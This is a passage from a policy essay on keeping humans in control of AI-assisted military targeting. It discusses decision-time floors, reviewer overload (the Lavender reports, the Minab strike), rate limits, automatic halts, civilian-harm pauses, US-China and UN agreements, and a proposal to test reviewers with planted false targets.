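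Reports about Israel's Lavender system suggest that five seconds is far too short for many decisions. An intelligence officer quoted by Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, spent 20 seconds on each target, four times the proposed minimum, and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Longer reviews would matter more than the legal minimum, and Viteznik points out that commanders could still require them where civilians are numerous or the target is ambiguous.

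ARI concedes that a floor would put American forces at a disadvantage against a rival that engages at machine speed. The size of the disadvantage depends on the engagement. A five-second wait adds about 0.1% to a strike that takes an hour, and a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres in that time. But if two automated boats can detect each other and fire within three seconds, the one that has to wait another five seconds takes nearly three times as long to fire. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 3.5 kilometres during the wait.

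So the floor does very little harm in the cases it is meant for, and the exemptions cover many of the cases where it would be disastrous. Drone combat falls between the two, because a drone can be both a target and an immediate threat. Commanders would probably waive the floor there, and the waiver could gradually become normal practice unless it expired after a few days and they had to report each use. A rival couldn't verify that the floor existed and would have little reason to copy it, so a country should adopt one only if it would be worth having even if no rival did the same.

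### People on a conveyor belt

Hill and Gerras object more broadly that putting a person into a machine-speed chain can make the whole system worse. They compare the person to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates as they pass on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, she hides the ones she misses in her hat, and the supervisor, seeing no unwrapped chocolates get through, orders the belt to run faster.

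They published the essay in September 2024, as a later article by Gerras, Hill and Spahr (2024) confirms, although the college's website has since displayed a 2026 date above it. Their argument runs roughly as follows. More sensors and more autonomous weapons produce more decisions, each of which is harder and more urgent. People can't keep up, so a queue forms. Every delay also makes the next recommendation more out of date. Soldiers dislike giving up and have nobody free to help them, so they improvise in ways such as these:

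- They approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains.
- They accept the software's advice without the required checks.
- They change the settings without permission, for example by showing themselves less information or letting the software decide more cases alone.

Formally, a person still controls every decision, but Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI built only to advise.

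Hill and Gerras's description of human behaviour has held up well. Their essay came out about seventeen months before the Iran war, and the bypassed warnings at Minab are close to what they predicted, although nobody has shown that the commanders were overwhelmed in the way the essay describes.

Their conclusion is less convincing, because they assume that nobody can slow the flow of targets. In missile defence that's true, since the enemy decides when the missiles arrive. But another Lavender user they quote complained of always having 36,000 more targets waiting, and the Israeli army's own software had produced that queue. At 20 seconds each, one person could go through it in 200 hours. Proper 20-minute reviews would take 12,000 hours, or 15 days for a hundred people working eight-hour shifts. Some targets would be lost in that time, but the army could choose how fast to work.

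Removing the person doesn't correct a wrong database either. It would have helped at Minab only if the software had compared the database record with a recent photograph, and a headquarters can have the software do that while keeping the person.

### Rate limits and automatic halts

Under a rate limit, the software sends a reviewer a new target only after they have finished with the last one. Three reviewers who each spend 20 minutes on a target therefore receive a total of nine an hour, however many the software has found. The remaining targets wait in a queue, ordered by how soon they might disappear. Reviewers then have much less reason to bundle decisions or skip checks.

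An opponent can fill the queue with decoys that look urgent, and some real targets will escape while reviewers deal with the decoys. Rate limits should apply to attacks but not to defensive fire, because a ship that may fire only ten interceptors a minute will lose to an enemy who sends fifty drones.

Armed forces could also limit how often an automated weapon fires. In the invented clash between patrol boats in a strait, each boat might be allowed one shot before it had to wait for a person to approve another. The fight would then probably stop after a few shots instead of spreading to the shore batteries. But an enemy who knew the rule could sacrifice one boat to draw the shot and attack with a second.

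An automatic halt stops a system when it behaves unexpectedly, for example when its sensors disagree or it starts firing far more often than usual. The difficulty is that it can also stop a system that is working properly. Suppose an air-defence network makes 10,000 identifications a day, one of which is dangerously wrong. If one in 1,000 correct identifications triggered the halt, the network would stop unnecessarily about ten times a day, and the crew would soon disable the halt.

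Automatic halts can cause problems of their own, as stock exchanges have found. After the crash of 2010, American exchanges began pausing trade in a share for five minutes when its price moved too far too quickly. On August 24, 2015, they imposed nearly 1,300 pauses, some of which made it harder for traders to value related funds. For weapons, halting one launcher at a time would do less damage than halting a whole network. An enemy might also trigger a halt by feeding the system strange data just before an attack, so a halted system should keep its sensors running and hand control to its crew.

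Rivals can't easily verify such limits, because a software update could remove them overnight, but they can watch what ships and aircraft do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. A similar rule on how close automated boats may come to other ships and when they may use targeting radar would let each navy detect violations without reading the other's code.

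### A pause after civilian harm

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an article by Brian Hudson, borrows an idea from software engineering called an error budget. When an online service fails more often than its engineers have agreed to allow, they stop releasing new features until they find and fix the cause. Hudson wants Congress to set a similar rule for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and the approvals, and require the Pentagon to publicly explain the system's role.

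At Minab, the military's early damage assessments pointed to American responsibility within a week. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign and some 410 a day over the next eleven. After a week they had hit roughly 3,500 of the 13,000 targets they would hit in 38 days, so a pause then could have covered nearly three-quarters of the total. "Comparable missions" could have meant strikes on fixed sites whose records nobody had recently checked. Attacks on mobile missile launchers could have continued, because they don't depend on ten-year-old records of buildings.

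The rule gives an enemy a reason to fake a massacre, or to put weapons beside a school in the hope that a strike will trigger the pause. Requiring credible evidence reduces the risk from faked incidents, but the same mistake may happen again while investigators gather that evidence. A commander could also avoid triggering the rule by investigating slowly. An independent body would therefore need the power to start the pause, and officers still fighting would need to learn what the review had found.

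According to Hudson, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack, but it wouldn't require an automatic pause.

### What governments have agreed

The best-known agreement on AI and nuclear weapons is a single sentence from President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping's meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first such statement by the two countries.

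It is a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It also covers only the final decision. A launch would still count as under "human control" if a president approved it 20 seconds after software had interpreted the warning and ranked the options. France and Britain have gone further, with a policy of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That would include at least some of the analysis a leader sees, though outsiders could hardly check whether the policy was followed.

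On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows", but doesn't propose a minimum time for a decision.

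The UN General Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It isn't binding, and every state with nuclear weapons opposed it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The United States and Russia had voted against it in committee, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). American diplomats complained that a companion resolution on military AI in general could lead to a "global governance regime", but it also passed, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The Assembly put the nuclear question on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

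The United States and China returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control and doesn't mention any agreement on military operations. As *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out, neither side has explained how the understanding would work, so "involved" could mean an hour of review or one tap on a screen.

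The leaders of China, Russia and the United States also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. It sets no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended that month with a watered-down agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

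Communication links are more modest and probably more useful. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. A direct line lets a government ask what happened before it responds to an incident, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense.

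In September 2026 the Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. By mid-November disagreements within the American administration had slowed the military talks, according to the Russian magazine Profil, citing the *South China Morning Post*. The two sides do not appear to have signed the memorandum by early December.

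In the clash in the strait, one admiral could use an incident channel to tell the other that a boat had malfunctioned, and both could order the rest to hold fire. But an aggressor could give the same explanation while preparing the next attack, so the admiral who receives it should ask for a visible step, such as withdrawing the other boats.

### Using AI to buy time

Software could also create the delay itself if a force sensed and checked quickly but committed slowly. In his commentary for RSIS, Phua distinguishes five kinds of response to a warning. The speeds and approvals in the table are invented examples of how a government could treat each kind differently.

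| Response | Earliest time | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal alert | Seconds | Software or a duty officer |
| Reversible readiness, such as recalling crews | Minutes | Local commander |
| Visible military movements | Hours | Defence minister |
| Public signalling | Hours | Head of government |
| Alliance commitments | Days | Governments together |

In 1995 Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway, which was carrying scientific instruments, was an attack. Software that matched its path to known research flights within seconds, or found Norway's advance notice of the launch, would have given them more time to think. Under this plan, software issues the warning and searches for an innocent explanation at machine speed, while visible moves wait for a human decision. This also leaves room for the pauses that George thought diplomacy needs.

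In the 100-minute strike cycle, faster analysis saves 39 minutes. A commander could use 20 of them for a separate check with new evidence and still strike after 81 minutes. The weakness is that nothing in the software prevents the commander from skipping the check and using the time to attack more targets.

Present incentives favour more strikes. Hegseth's January memorandum requires monthly reports on "operational cycle-time", and a staff that reports its speed every month will tend to use any time it saves to go faster. If it also had to report the share of wrong targets, it would have a reason to use some of that time for checking. A rate limit would do more, if only a headquarters above the one doing the targeting could raise it.

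Building in delay also requires enough staff to check targets. The XVIII Airborne Corps reported doing with 20 people what had once taken 2,000. The 333 hours needed to check 1,000 targets would take 42 people one eight-hour shift, which is about 2% of the staff supposedly saved. Even if the true saving were a tenth as large, it would free several times as many people as the checks require. An army that dismisses everyone its software replaces has chosen not to use the time saved for checking.

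Governments would soon abandon any of these rules if waiting seemed likely to lose them the war. A government whose missiles could be destroyed in ten minutes will use faster warning to launch sooner, whatever it promised in peacetime. Using AI to gain time therefore works best for strikes on fixed sites, where waiting loses little, and for countries that have already made their forces hard to destroy.

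### Testing whether a pause does anything

Any of these procedures can become a formality. Reviewers may wait out the required time without using it to review the target, or sign because the first reviewer did. Experiments with enforced waits and similar rules have had mixed results, so a headquarters can't assume that its own rule is effective. The approval rate doesn't show whether the rule works, because a staff that approves 1,000 targets out of 1,000 may be careless or may have an excellent list.

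A better test would borrow from airport security, where some X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a real suitcase to check whether the screener notices. A headquarters could likewise slip 20 false targets into a list of 1,000, with a lock that stops anyone from assigning a weapon to them. The pause is probably useful if reviewers catch 18 of the false targets, but mostly a formality if they catch 3.

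The same test can show how long the pause should be. If reviewers catch 12 of the 20 after five minutes and still only 12 after twenty minutes, the staff would do better to use the extra 15 minutes to get a new photograph.
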